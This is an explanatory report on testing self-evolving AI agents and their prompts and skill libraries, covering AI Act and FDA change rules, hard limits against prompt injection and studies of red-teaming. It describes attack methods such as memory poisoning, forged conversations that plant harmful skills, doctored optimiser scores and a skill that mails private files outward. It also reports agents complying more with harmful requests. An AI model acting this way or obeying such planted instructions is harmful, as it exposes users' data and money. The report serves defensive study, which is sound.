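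It is less clear which prompt edits would count as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) lists "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may alter a system's risk. CERRE is a think tank on regulation, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper. When the paper came out, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

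CERRE suggests borrowing from related laws. EU guidance on product rules lets a company skip repeat tests on aspects a modification didn't affect. A factor in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, is whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely. That question would suit agents well because it applies equally to a one-line deletion and a new tool. However, the developer may need an adversarial search to answer it.

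The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits the plan along with its application to market the device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

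- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria for acceptance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

The two models differ in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III carry out their own conformity assessments, so a company can approve its own plan in advance.

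A shop could write a similar plan for its refund assistant. The plan might let the optimiser change the wording, the examples and the order of the questions, but not the identity check or the refund limit. The refund candidate would have fallen outside this plan regardless of its score. The testing protocol could also include an adversarial search on every version, so advance approval and a compulsory gate are compatible.

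The AI Act's approach uses the version that went through the assessment as its reference point, not last week's prompt. This also offers some protection against slow decline, as long as someone keeps measuring against that version.

Two difficulties remain. First, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, whereas an optimiser proposes changes in response to the latest failures. Second, an approved change to one part can make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for ward alarms. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it, within a plan declared in advance, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its maker used to validate it, so it may perform worse even though nobody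 has changed it. Skills in a library can depend on one another in a similar way.

### Limits on what the agent can do

The argument for hard limits begins with the language model itself:

1. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably keep them apart.
2. Attackers can rephrase an attack without end, so a search that finds nothing leaves other attacks untried.
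3. A control outside the model, such as a payment limit in code, holds whatever the model decides, and an optimiser that only rewrites the prompt can't remove it.
4. Work on such controls therefore protects every future version of the prompt, whereas a test covers one version.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the first of these points in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can fix this by sending the query and the data separately, because a database treats them as different things. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the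 text so far.

He therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its powers. He mainly advises building safeguards that restrict the system's actions and don't rely on a language model. For example, when the model reads a message from a stranger, its privileges should drop to the stranger's. Developers should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. None of this rules out adversarial testing, and he also supports measures that merely make attacks harder, such as marking outside text as data.

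Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

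The refund assistant has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their records and pays out money. An employee could approve every payment. Alternatively, the shop could restrict refunds to the card used for the original purchase, much as Meta suggests letting an email agent write only to trusted recipients. An impostor might still trigger a refund but would not receive the money.

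Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that some background work leaves no good moment to involve a person. Saved skills raise another problem, because the rule applies within a session but a skill persists from one session to the next. An agent could read a hostile web page in a session with no access to private data and save a skill influenced by it. Weeks later, it could load that skill in a session where it has private data and a payment tool but reads nothing from outsiders. The rule would cover this only if the developers treated the skill as untrustworthy input, even though the agent wrote it.

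NVIDIA's *Deploy Self-Evolving Agents for Faster, More Secure Research* describes hard limits on Hermes, an agent that writes its own skills. Hermes runs in a sandbox where it can't read the credentials for Slack or Outlook and can't reach the public internet. A separate process copies in public data, which Hermes can only read. A proxy blocks any connection that isn't on an approved list; as NVIDIA puts it, "The network policy is code, not a prompt." These limits reduce the damage a bad skill can do, but they don't remove the skill. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the skills survive even when the sandbox is destroyed, because the operator restores them from a snapshot.

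OpenAI also supports proportionate review in its security guide, and agrees that "Instructions alone are a weak defense." In its example, a coding agent reads a planted instruction to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may comply, but the code repository's rules should block the change before it reaches production. OpenAI still wants companies to test such limits with malicious inputs and attempts to bypass them.

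Roy Belio of Red Hat measured the effect of such limits in *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (2026). He wanted to test the controls around an agent called OpenClaw separately from the model's own tendency to refuse attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so he used a version of Alibaba's Qwen from which that tendency had been removed.

Belio then sent 91 hostile prompts at each of three levels of hardening. At the lowest level there were no controls. The middle level moved the agent's tools into a separate container without sensitive credentials and restricted its network access. The highest level added a classifier that screened inputs for prompt injection. These were the attack success rates, with ranges where several groups of prompts tested the same thing:

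| Type of attack | No controls | Separate container, restricted network | The same, plus input classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the wider computing cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing permitted tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Poisoning memory or configuration | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

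The 91 prompts fell into 15 groups of about six each, so one prompt can move a group's figure by about 17 percentage points. The apparent rise in the last two rows after Belio added the classifier may be noise. The zeros for stolen credentials are more convincing than the small sample alone would make them, because the container that ran the tools no longer held the credentials.

Belio attacked his own network restrictions and at first could extract a file through the service that the container used to look up internet addresses. The obvious correction to the rule didn't work. Hard limits therefore need adversarial testing too.

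Poisoned memory got past every level, which is the most important result for agents that evolve. An agent that learns has to write to its own memory and configuration. The container permits this, the network rules don't apply to it, and the classifier can't distinguish a malicious request to remember something from a legitimate one. The same route would let a bad skill into a library. Checking each entry's text may not be enough either. Belio cites A-MemGuard, a 2025 study in which detectors based on a single language model missed 66% of poisoned entries because each entry looked harmless on its own. This is a reason to check how an agent behaves with what it has saved, even when it runs under good limits.

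Hard limits would work very well for the refund assistant's identity check. The shop could move the check into the payment tool, which would issue refunds only after a separate program had confirmed the customer's identity. An optimiser could then delete the line from the prompt without weakening the protection. But some duties are hard to write as code. A program can enforce a £100 limit, but it can't easily decide whether a reply reveals too much about another customer, or whether the assistant has talked someone out of a refund they were owed.

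### What the law requires now

As of October 2026, the AI Act doesn't require a company that only changes prompts to run an adversarial gate.

Article 55 of the Act does require providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing of those models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations falls in this category. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach it.

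A shop that builds an assistant on such a model is not the model's provider. It could become one by modifying the model heavily, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used for the original training, and rewriting a prompt involves no training. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, have discussed measuring how far a modified model's behaviour has changed instead, but that approach also concerns altered models, and a new prompt does not alter the model.

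Prompts can create other duties, however. In CERRE's example, a company connects to a general-purpose chat system and uses a prompt template to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't altered the model. The system would need a conformity assessment, and later prompt changes could count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, but it doesn't require an automated search for attacks after each edit. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include customer refunds.

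The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether hundreds of small prompt revisions would together count as a significant design change. In the United States, the FDA's plans are optional and cover only medical devices.

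### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

- **How often does automatic evolution make an agent less safe?** If safety losses are rare and mostly follow from edits to tools or safety rules, proportionate testing makes sense. If routine edits often cause them, a developer who waits for a change in permissions will miss many.
- **What does adversarial search add?** A regression suite, a scanner and a careful reviewer might already find most faults. The case for making search compulsory depends on the number and seriousness of those they miss.
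- **What does a pass prove?** David C's point about endless rephrasing means that no search can show an agent to be secure. It could still show that a candidate is harder to exploit than a worse one, which may be all that a promotion decision needs.
- **How much harm appears only after promotion?** The argument that removal comes too late favours a gate only if the fault is visible at the time of the test. Harm that emerges from later combinations of skills, or from new attacks, leaves more work for monitoring and hard limits.
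- **What does the gate cost?** The bill includes computing, staff time and delay, as well as useful candidates that the gate wrongly blocks. A test that takes ten minutes could run before every promotion, whereas few developers would accept one that takes a week.

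## How automatically evolved instructions become unsafe

How often evolution makes an agent less safe depends on what the agent learns from. It may learn from ordinary work and keep whatever proves useful, or it may carry out a harmful request and save the method as a success. An attacker may also tamper with the conversations or scores that the optimiser relies on. Researchers use the term "misevolution" for a decline in safety caused by an agent's own self-improvement, as Shao and colleagues did in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025).

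A developer can protect the scores from attackers and try to keep harmful requests out of the learning process, but ordinary work is harder to exclude because the agent is supposed to get better at it.

### Learning from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether agents that practise only on harmless tasks become more willing to carry out harmful ones. Each agent distilled short lessons from its past tasks and stored them in a memory, while the model's weights stayed the same. For a new task x, the agent's output was

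y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the model and M(x) the lessons most relevant to the task, which the software added to the prompt. A skill library works in much the same way.

Some agents practised on WebArena, a set of ordinary web tasks, and then took two safety tests for web agents, BrowserART and part of Agent-SafetyBench. Others practised on harmless chores in a simulated household and then received harmful household instructions, both from SafeAgentBench. The memory was complete before testing began. These are the attack success rates before and after practice, in per cent:

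| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
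| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |
| Average | 47.1 → 59.0 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 22.5 → 30.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, although some rises on Agent-SafetyBench were under two points. Claude had the lowest rates on both web tests, but on the household test it had the highest rate at both the start and the end.

In a second experiment, the agents kept adding to their memories as they worked. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and the agents became even less safe in runs of more than 800 steps. Retrieving more lessons per task also made them less safe, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

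Making a prompt longer can change a model's behaviour regardless of what is added, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. In this experiment, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with the lessons, but only to 38% with the extra instructions. Across the five models compared, the rate with the extra instructions stayed within 3.3 points of the original on both benchmarks. The content of the lessons therefore explains most of the change.

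The researchers also read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons described how to complete a task. Some were general routines, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, and others were harmless in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Harmless tasks give an agent plenty of practice at completing tasks and hardly any at refusing them, much as the refund optimiser's 50 honest customers gave it no reason to keep the identity check.

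Some of the decline occurred because the agents became more capable of causing harm, not because they became less cautious. On the household benchmark, between 18% and 39% of the changed responses, depending on the model, arose mainly because the lessons corrected formatting errors that had previously blocked the task. A gate should still count these cases, since an agent that is safe only because it makes mistakes won't stay safe as it improves.

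When the researchers added 50 harmful tasks to GPT-4o's practice and saved its refusals as experience, attack success rose much less. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. Saving successful executions of the harmful tasks instead raised attack success further.

These results weaken the case for proportionate testing. The agents gained no new tools or permissions, so an adversarial search would not have been required under a rule that applies only to such changes. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The agents also used whatever lessons the software retrieved, without human review.

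### Prompt optimisers and refusals

Prompt optimisation replaces the standing instructions, so the results for retrieved lessons may not apply to it. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing its effects. The team, from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, started with a one-line prompt asking GPT-4.1 to be a helpful assistant. The optimiser TextGrad revised the prompt over 50 steps, using scores from a separate model, and the team tested the versions on harmful requests that the optimiser hadn't seen.

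Optimising the prompt for a helpfulness score made it slightly safer. Its attack success rate started at 7% and never exceeded 5% afterwards. The optimiser had already added safety instructions after the first batch of requests, which suggests that the score gave some credit for declining harmful requests. With a correctness score, the attack success rate rose from 8% to a peak of 27%. With a different helpfulness score, designed to be more separate from harmlessness, it rose from 8% to 24%.

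Nobody had tampered with these scores, and a developer could have chosen any of them in good faith. Whether the prompt became safer or more dangerous depended on that choice.

But every request in the optimiser's training set was harmful, unlike a set of refund conversations. Neither study optimises a prompt for an ordinary task and then measures refusals, which is the test a developer using GEPA would most want to see. The correctness result shows that optimising for an honest score can weaken refusals, but not how often this happens in normal use.

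### Harmful requests saved as skills

Git, the system programmers use to track changes to their code, can automatically run scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as when someone switches to another version of a project. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a user asks Claude Code to write a hook that reads the project's private configuration files and sends them to "the team's endpoint", and to save this as the standard convention. The agent complies, and AutoSkill turns the procedure into a skill.

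In a later session, the agent receives a request for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of a project, including the house method of synchronising configuration. It loads the skill and writes a hook that sends the private files to an outside address. Without the skill, it answers the same request with a script that copies template files locally and sends nothing.

The library also affected a task unrelated to Git. When asked to set up a software container (a package that holds a program and what it needs to run), the agent without skills wrote no file. With the library, it completed the job, but its script also collected the whole environment, which can include passwords, for transmission. The agent with the library would still have scored higher on a test of usefulness.

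A reviewer might also miss such a skill. The model that graded the skills gave the Git skill the maximum score for unsafe content and four out of five for stealth. A stealth score of four means that the unsafe step looks legitimate to reviewers unless they are thinking about security.

The benchmark repeats this pattern in 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode starts with three malicious tasks followed by three related harmless ones, and this sequence runs three times. The evolution method updates the skill library after every three tasks. Each episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the library carries over between tasks, so later changes in behaviour should come from the saved skills.

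The researchers ran four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five evolution methods each, and also tested the method built into Hermes. All 21 combinations wrote at least one unsafe skill. Nineteen retrieved an unsafe skill in a new session, and 15 caused harm there. A second judge model, from a different company, found harm in 14.

The figure of 21 is the least informative, because a combination counts if it writes even one unsafe skill in 25 episodes. In a control experiment with no malicious tasks, 15 of the 21 combinations still wrote at least one skill that the original judge rated unsafe. Some of these ratings are probably false alarms. When people labelled 100 skills, the judge had flagged 4 of the 60 that they considered safe.

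The rate of harm in the new session is a better guide, because the 15 gives equal weight to Claude Code with EvoSkill, which caused harm in 23 of its 75 final tasks, and OpenClaw with a method called SkillsVote, which did so in only 2. EvoSkill's rate was between 25.3% and 30.7% on every agent, while AutoSkill's ranged from 14.7% on OpenClaw to 29.3% on Codex. SkillOpt, which maintains one document and accepts an edit only if it improves a validation score, produced unsafe text but caused no harm in the new sessions on any agent.

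### What counted as success

EvoSkill's poor result is partly due to how the benchmark scores malicious tasks. For methods that learn from outcomes, the benchmark counts completing the harmful request as a success. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treats a refusal as a fault to correct. During learning on Hermes, the agent carried out 83.6% of malicious tasks with EvoSkill, compared with 43.6% without evolution.

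This is a fair test of a system that learns from user satisfaction, since a malicious user is satisfied when the agent obeys, but it is less fair when the developer scores harmful completions as failures. Such scoring should help with EvoSkill, SkillsVote and SkillOpt, which all use task outcomes, though AutoSkill and Hermes's own method can write skills whether or not the task succeeded.

All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Before any evolution, they carried out between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks. If the model refused more of these requests, a method such as AutoSkill would probably have fewer harmful procedures to save.

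Evolution made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more compliant with malicious tasks in 17. Developers who choose an evolution method only for its usefulness could easily pick a dangerous one.

Checking skills by their text may also miss some that lead to harm. In one episode, OpenClaw with EvoSkill caused harm in two of the three final tasks, although the log showed no unsafe skill in use. The log may have missed an unsafe skill, or a skill that the judge rated safe may have been enough to cause the harm.

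### The unexplained 16%

To find out how much of the harm the malicious tasks caused, the researchers replaced them with harmless ones and kept everything else the same. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, or about one task in 75 for each combination. The agents remained about as useful, completing 52.9% of the final tasks compared with 50.1% before.

Another experiment seems to contradict this. It varied the number of malicious tasks for two of the combinations (Claude Code with AutoSkill, and Hermes with its own method). Average harm in the new session was 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine, but it was already 16.0% with no malicious tasks.

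The 16.0% apparently comes from agents that had done no tasks yet and had empty skill libraries, so it doesn't seem to measure harmless practice. In the detailed results, these agents score zero on every learning-phase measure, including completion of harmless tasks, and no skills have ratings.

16.0% is much too high a baseline for agents without skills. In the main experiment, agents without evolution caused almost no harm in the new session, and the researchers had checked that an agent without skills stayed safe on every harmless task when they built the benchmark. The same two combinations averaged only 4.0% in the control with harmless tasks, after writing skills.

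Other results are also inconsistent between the two experiments. After all nine malicious tasks, Claude Code with AutoSkill had a harm rate of 34.7% in this experiment, more than double its rate in the main one, though the order of tasks appears to be the same. Hermes with an empty library completed 42.7% of the final tasks here, compared with 13.3% for Hermes without evolution in the main experiment, as scored by the second judge. The tasks, settings or runs may have differed in ways that *Practice Makes Unsafe* doesn't explain.

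The 16.0% is therefore poor evidence that harmless practice leads to harm. The rise to 35.3% is also hard to interpret, because the agents apparently started with empty libraries and had done both harmless and malicious tasks by that point. The control with harmless tasks is a better test because both groups of agents had evolved libraries. It supports the claim that most of the harm in the new sessions came from the malicious tasks.

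Adding harmless tasks didn't reliably clean up a library that already contained an unsafe procedure. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks in each update, instead of keeping them separate, changed average harm in the new session by less than 2.5 points. The researchers propose a remedy, SafeEvolve, that removes unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills that later cause harm.

### Doctored scores

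An attacker who can alter an optimiser's scores can do more damage than one who only submits harmful requests. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues showed this by telling the optimiser to improve helpfulness while giving it a score that measured harmfulness. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose by 48 percentage points, from about 7% to about 54%. One of the resulting prompts instructed the model to ignore its internal safety protocols. With a second optimiser, Trace, the increase was 45 points.

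This attack requires control of the scoring system. That might be possible if the developer buys scores from an outside service or relies on human raters whom nobody checks.

In an easier attack, the attacker adds text that looks like a high score to a request. The optimiser reads the request alongside the real scores and can confuse the two. This raised the attack success rate by 0.23 when the optimiser used the helpfulness score, which had previously made the prompt safer, and by 0.48 when it used the correctness score. The second increase was as large as when the attacker controlled the scoring.

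Clearly marking where each request begins and ends reduced the effect from 0.23 to 0.07 with no loss in the optimised score, so developers have little reason not to do it. But the markers don't help if the real score is corrupt or badly chosen.

These increases compare the starting prompt with the worst of the 50 steps, not the final version. Using the worst step is sensible when nobody knows where a developer will stop, but it overstates the danger to someone who installs a safer version from the same run. A gate that tests the version about to go live would avoid this overstatement.

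The attacks above also used only harmful requests. In a more realistic test, a tenth of the requests were harmful and carried false scores, while most of the rest were harmless. The increase in that test was 0.10. The study includes no run of the same mixture without false scores, so the mixture itself could have caused some of that increase.

### Forged conversations

In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attack the process that turns conversations into skills. They tested the attack on AutoSkill, on Voyager, which stores skills as code, and on ExpeL, which stores reflections on past successes and failures. Despite the paper's title, they did not test it on EvoSkill.

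The basic attack is a short conversation in which a user requests something harmful, the assistant provides it, and the user praises the answer and asks the agent to remember it. The attacker writes all three turns, including the assistant's, so the agent's model never gets to refuse the request. The experiment therefore tests only whether the skill-writing process will learn from a forged record. An ordinary customer usually can't write the assistant's side of a conversation, but an attacker might do so through a feature that imports old chats or by accessing the stored logs.

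In the main tests, AutoSkill ran on GPT-4o mini and the attacker had up to four attempts per case. Kim and colleagues report success rates of 43.5% for creating a harmful skill, 54.6% for making one worse and 49.9% for reinforcing one. According to their detailed table, all three figures come from the reinforcement attack, measured against each goal, although they present them as the results of three separate attacks. The attack designed to create skills succeeded in 51.6% of cases and the one designed to make them worse in 57.5%, both higher than the corresponding headline figures.

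The researchers then asked the agents questions that looked innocent but resembled the planted skills. These are the shares of harmful responses, averaged over eight kinds of harm:

| Agent | Without the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| Voyager | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| ExpeL | 8.8% | 15.2% |

These averages match the results for the individual categories. The researchers chose questions likely to retrieve the planted skills, so the averages don't predict the rate of harm in ordinary use. The attack also made ExpeL less useful, raising its rate of outright refusals from 16.2% to 51.0%.

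PAIR, a jailbreak search from 2023, produced harmful responses in 33.6% of cases against AutoSkill, compared with 19.2% for planted skills. Planted skills still have an advantage for an attacker because they remain after the conversation ends. If each user has a separate library, the damage may stay within the attacker's own account, but a shared library could spread it to other customers.

Two defensive instructions in the system prompt reduced the harmful responses, but they also increased refusals and didn't stop the agent from saving the skills.

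### Harmless tasks and harmful requests

Learning from harmless tasks looks almost safe in one published study and consistently unsafe in another, but the two studies measure different things.

| What the agent learned from | Harm during harmless tasks | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks only | 1.5% on average in new sessions (*Practice Makes Unsafe*) | Higher for all seven models on all three benchmarks (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) |
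| Malicious and harmless tasks | 13.1% on average in new sessions (*Practice Makes Unsafe*) | Higher in 17 of 21 combinations (*Practice Makes Unsafe*) |

A library built from harmless tasks contains few harmful steps for the agent to repeat, so the agent usually handles harmless requests safely. But the library also contains many examples of completing tasks, which can make the agent more likely to complete a harmful one.

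The studies used different agents, models and kinds of memory, so they don't show that any one agent would behave in both ways. The control in *Practice Makes Unsafe* had no malicious tasks on which to measure compliance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues concentrated on harmful requests and on whether agents completed harmless ones, and didn't count harm that nobody had asked for. A stronger experiment would evolve one library from clean tasks, then measure both compliance with malicious requests and unrequested harm.

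A gate for the refund assistant needs to test both hostile and ordinary requests. After a month of learning from honest customers, the assistant might handle every ordinary refund correctly and still be easier for an impostor to fool. If a malicious user had instead got it to save a procedure that copies receipts to an outside address, the harm would appear when an honest customer asked for a refund, and a search using only hostile requests could miss it. Some scenarios should therefore contain no attack, and the judge should check whether the assistant did anything the customer hadn't asked for.

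## What adversarial search finds that other checks miss

Many developers already read or scan new files, replay a regression suite, and sometimes run a new skill in a sandbox that records what the agent does. A gate that tests candidates with both hostile and ordinary requests overlaps with these checks. If they already catch nearly every unsafe candidate, requiring an adversarial search adds cost and delay for little benefit.

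| Check | What it examines | What it suits | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or scanning | The text and code in the file | Dangerous commands, deleted lines | Mild wording that the model acts on badly |
| Regression suite | Behaviour on fixed cases | The return of known faults | Faults nobody has written down |
| Watched sandbox | Files opened, programs started, data sent | Theft and tampering | Steps the agent skips during the run, misuse of permitted tools |
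| Adaptive search | Behaviour on inputs that change after each failure | Faults that need a particular kind of pressure | Faults outside the places where the attacker may write |

A single test with an impostor exposes the refund prompt that has no identity check, so that case is too easy to show how the checks differ. In a harder case, a later candidate might keep the identity check but add a sensible rule against asking for the same information twice. An impostor who claims to have already confirmed his identity may now get a refund. A comparison of the two files shows no missing lines, only a new rule that seems to make the assistant more polite. The regression suite passes because the recorded customers don't lie, and the sandbox records an ordinary call to the payment tool. But an attacker model that revises its story after every refusal has a fair chance of trying that claim.

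### Running a skill under observation

Scanners are fast but often miss malicious skills whose contents have been disguised. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, therefore built a detector that monitors what an agent does when it follows a skill in a sandbox. When the agent tries to open a sensitive file, such as one holding passwords, the detector returns a unique marker instead of the contents. It then tracks the marker through the agent's text, the programs the agent starts and the files they write. If marked data reaches an outside address that the developer hasn't approved, the detector reports a leak. It also reports programs from untrusted sources and writes outside permitted folders.

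On a synthetic benchmark, the detector caught 97% of 450 malicious skills, counting the original and two disguised versions of each. It wrongly flagged 2% of 150 harmless skills. That is only three false alarms, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Without the markers, detection hardly changed, but the false alarm rate rose to 16% because many harmless skills also open a sensitive file or use the network.

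Detection averaged 87% on 622 real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues left out another 81 whose effects they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A gate would have to deal with those too, and if the detector missed all of them, the overall detection rate would be about 77%.

In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to detect. This is a problem for a gate, because an agent that ignores an instruction during the test may follow it later with a real customer. In other misses, the skill needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs hit the 15-minute limit. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which also runs skills in a sandbox, warns that one attempt doesn't cover everything a skill can do, and that a run without malicious actions doesn't prove the skill harmless. In *Do Not Mention This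 to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills in public collections, sandbox runs with a 60-second limit left 4,130 suspicious candidates unconfirmed. An unknown number of those may act only after a certain date, on a production system, or when a user takes a particular action.

More varied runs would help expose harmful behavior. *SkillSentry* (2026) identifies a skill's stated purpose, generates suitable tasks, and fills the sandbox with bait such as fake credentials and private files. It runs each task with and without the skill from the same starting point. It counts a finding only if the harmful effect was completed, didn't occur in the run without the skill, and falls outside what the skill is supposed to do. A developer could adapt this for an evolved skill by using the current version, rather than no skill, as the control.

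These tools target skills that a stranger wrote to do harm, and some evolved skills closely resemble those. A marker would expose a procedure like the Git one in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, which sent private files to an outside address, provided the agent ran it. But most refund prompt failures don't involve stolen files. If the assistant pays an impostor, it uses a tool it has permission to use, and neither of the detector's rules applies. A check on the payment ledger would catch the payment, but only in a run where an impostor had already persuaded the assistant to pay.

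### Old attacks and new ones

A regression suite can contain attacks as well as ordinary requests, but only attacks that people already knew about.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives the clearest measurement of the difference. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, first published the results in January 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent working on a harmless task reads something that contains a planted instruction. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest existing attack succeeded against it 11% of the time.

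Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the benchmark's office tasks to write attacks specifically for this model. They tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings (travel, banking and workplace chat). The model was the same throughout, so a developer who relied on the old attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

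CAISI also repeated attacks without changing them. Across five harmful goals, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. About a fifth of the scenarios apparently withstood all 25 attempts, so repetition helps only where the attack sometimes works. The other scenarios need a different attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but exceeded 90% for most of them once the attacks were adapted to each defence. For two defences that rearrange or mark parts of the prompt, the rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. For a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. The rate was lower for one filter, at 71%. The researchers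 checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge doesn't explain these numbers.

The defence most similar to an evolved prompt is RPO, which uses an optimiser to write a protective prompt by training on known and automatically generated jailbreaks. Two kinds of automated attack beat it 98% and 96% of the time. Even though the prompt was optimised for safety, its protection didn't carry over to new attacks. A developer shouldn't expect better from an optimiser scored only on completed refunds.

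It is less certain how much of this applies to a promotion gate. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and they picked the method they thought most likely to work in each case. They also regard a generic search with a small budget, such as the 2023 tree search TAP, as inadequate. A gate that runs TAP for ten minutes before every promotion could therefore be inadequate by their standard. Their results show what a strong search finds, which is an upper limit on what a search small enough for routine use will find.

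Human attackers also did better than automated search, collectively succeeding every time on a subset of scenarios where the search succeeded 69% of the time. But they came from a public competition with more than 500 participants, and no company can assemble that many people to test a new refund prompt. Automated attackers have also improved since then, judging by Anthropic's results with Anvil.

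Both sets of results concern models from 2025 or earlier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which appeared about a year after the first study, covers 13 frontier models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on these models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but that is a low bar given the number of attempts. More usefully, CAISI also found that failure rates differed sharply between models and that the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. CAISI gives no rates for individual models and doesn't repeat the comparison between old and new attacks, so the paper doesn't show whether a gap as wide as 11% to 81% persists in current models.

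In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A regression suite of attacks that beat last year's assistant will therefore become less informative as the assistant improves, even if every case in it stays valid.

### Prompt optimisers as attackers

The software that writes candidates can also do the attacking. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, took three ordinary optimisers, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA, and rewarded them for dangerous answers instead of useful ones. The optimisers looked for the system prompt s* that maximises

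E[ J(x, M(s, x)) ]

where x is a harmful question, M(s, x) the model's answer under system prompt s, and J a danger score between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the objective for normal prompt optimisation, with danger in place of the task score.

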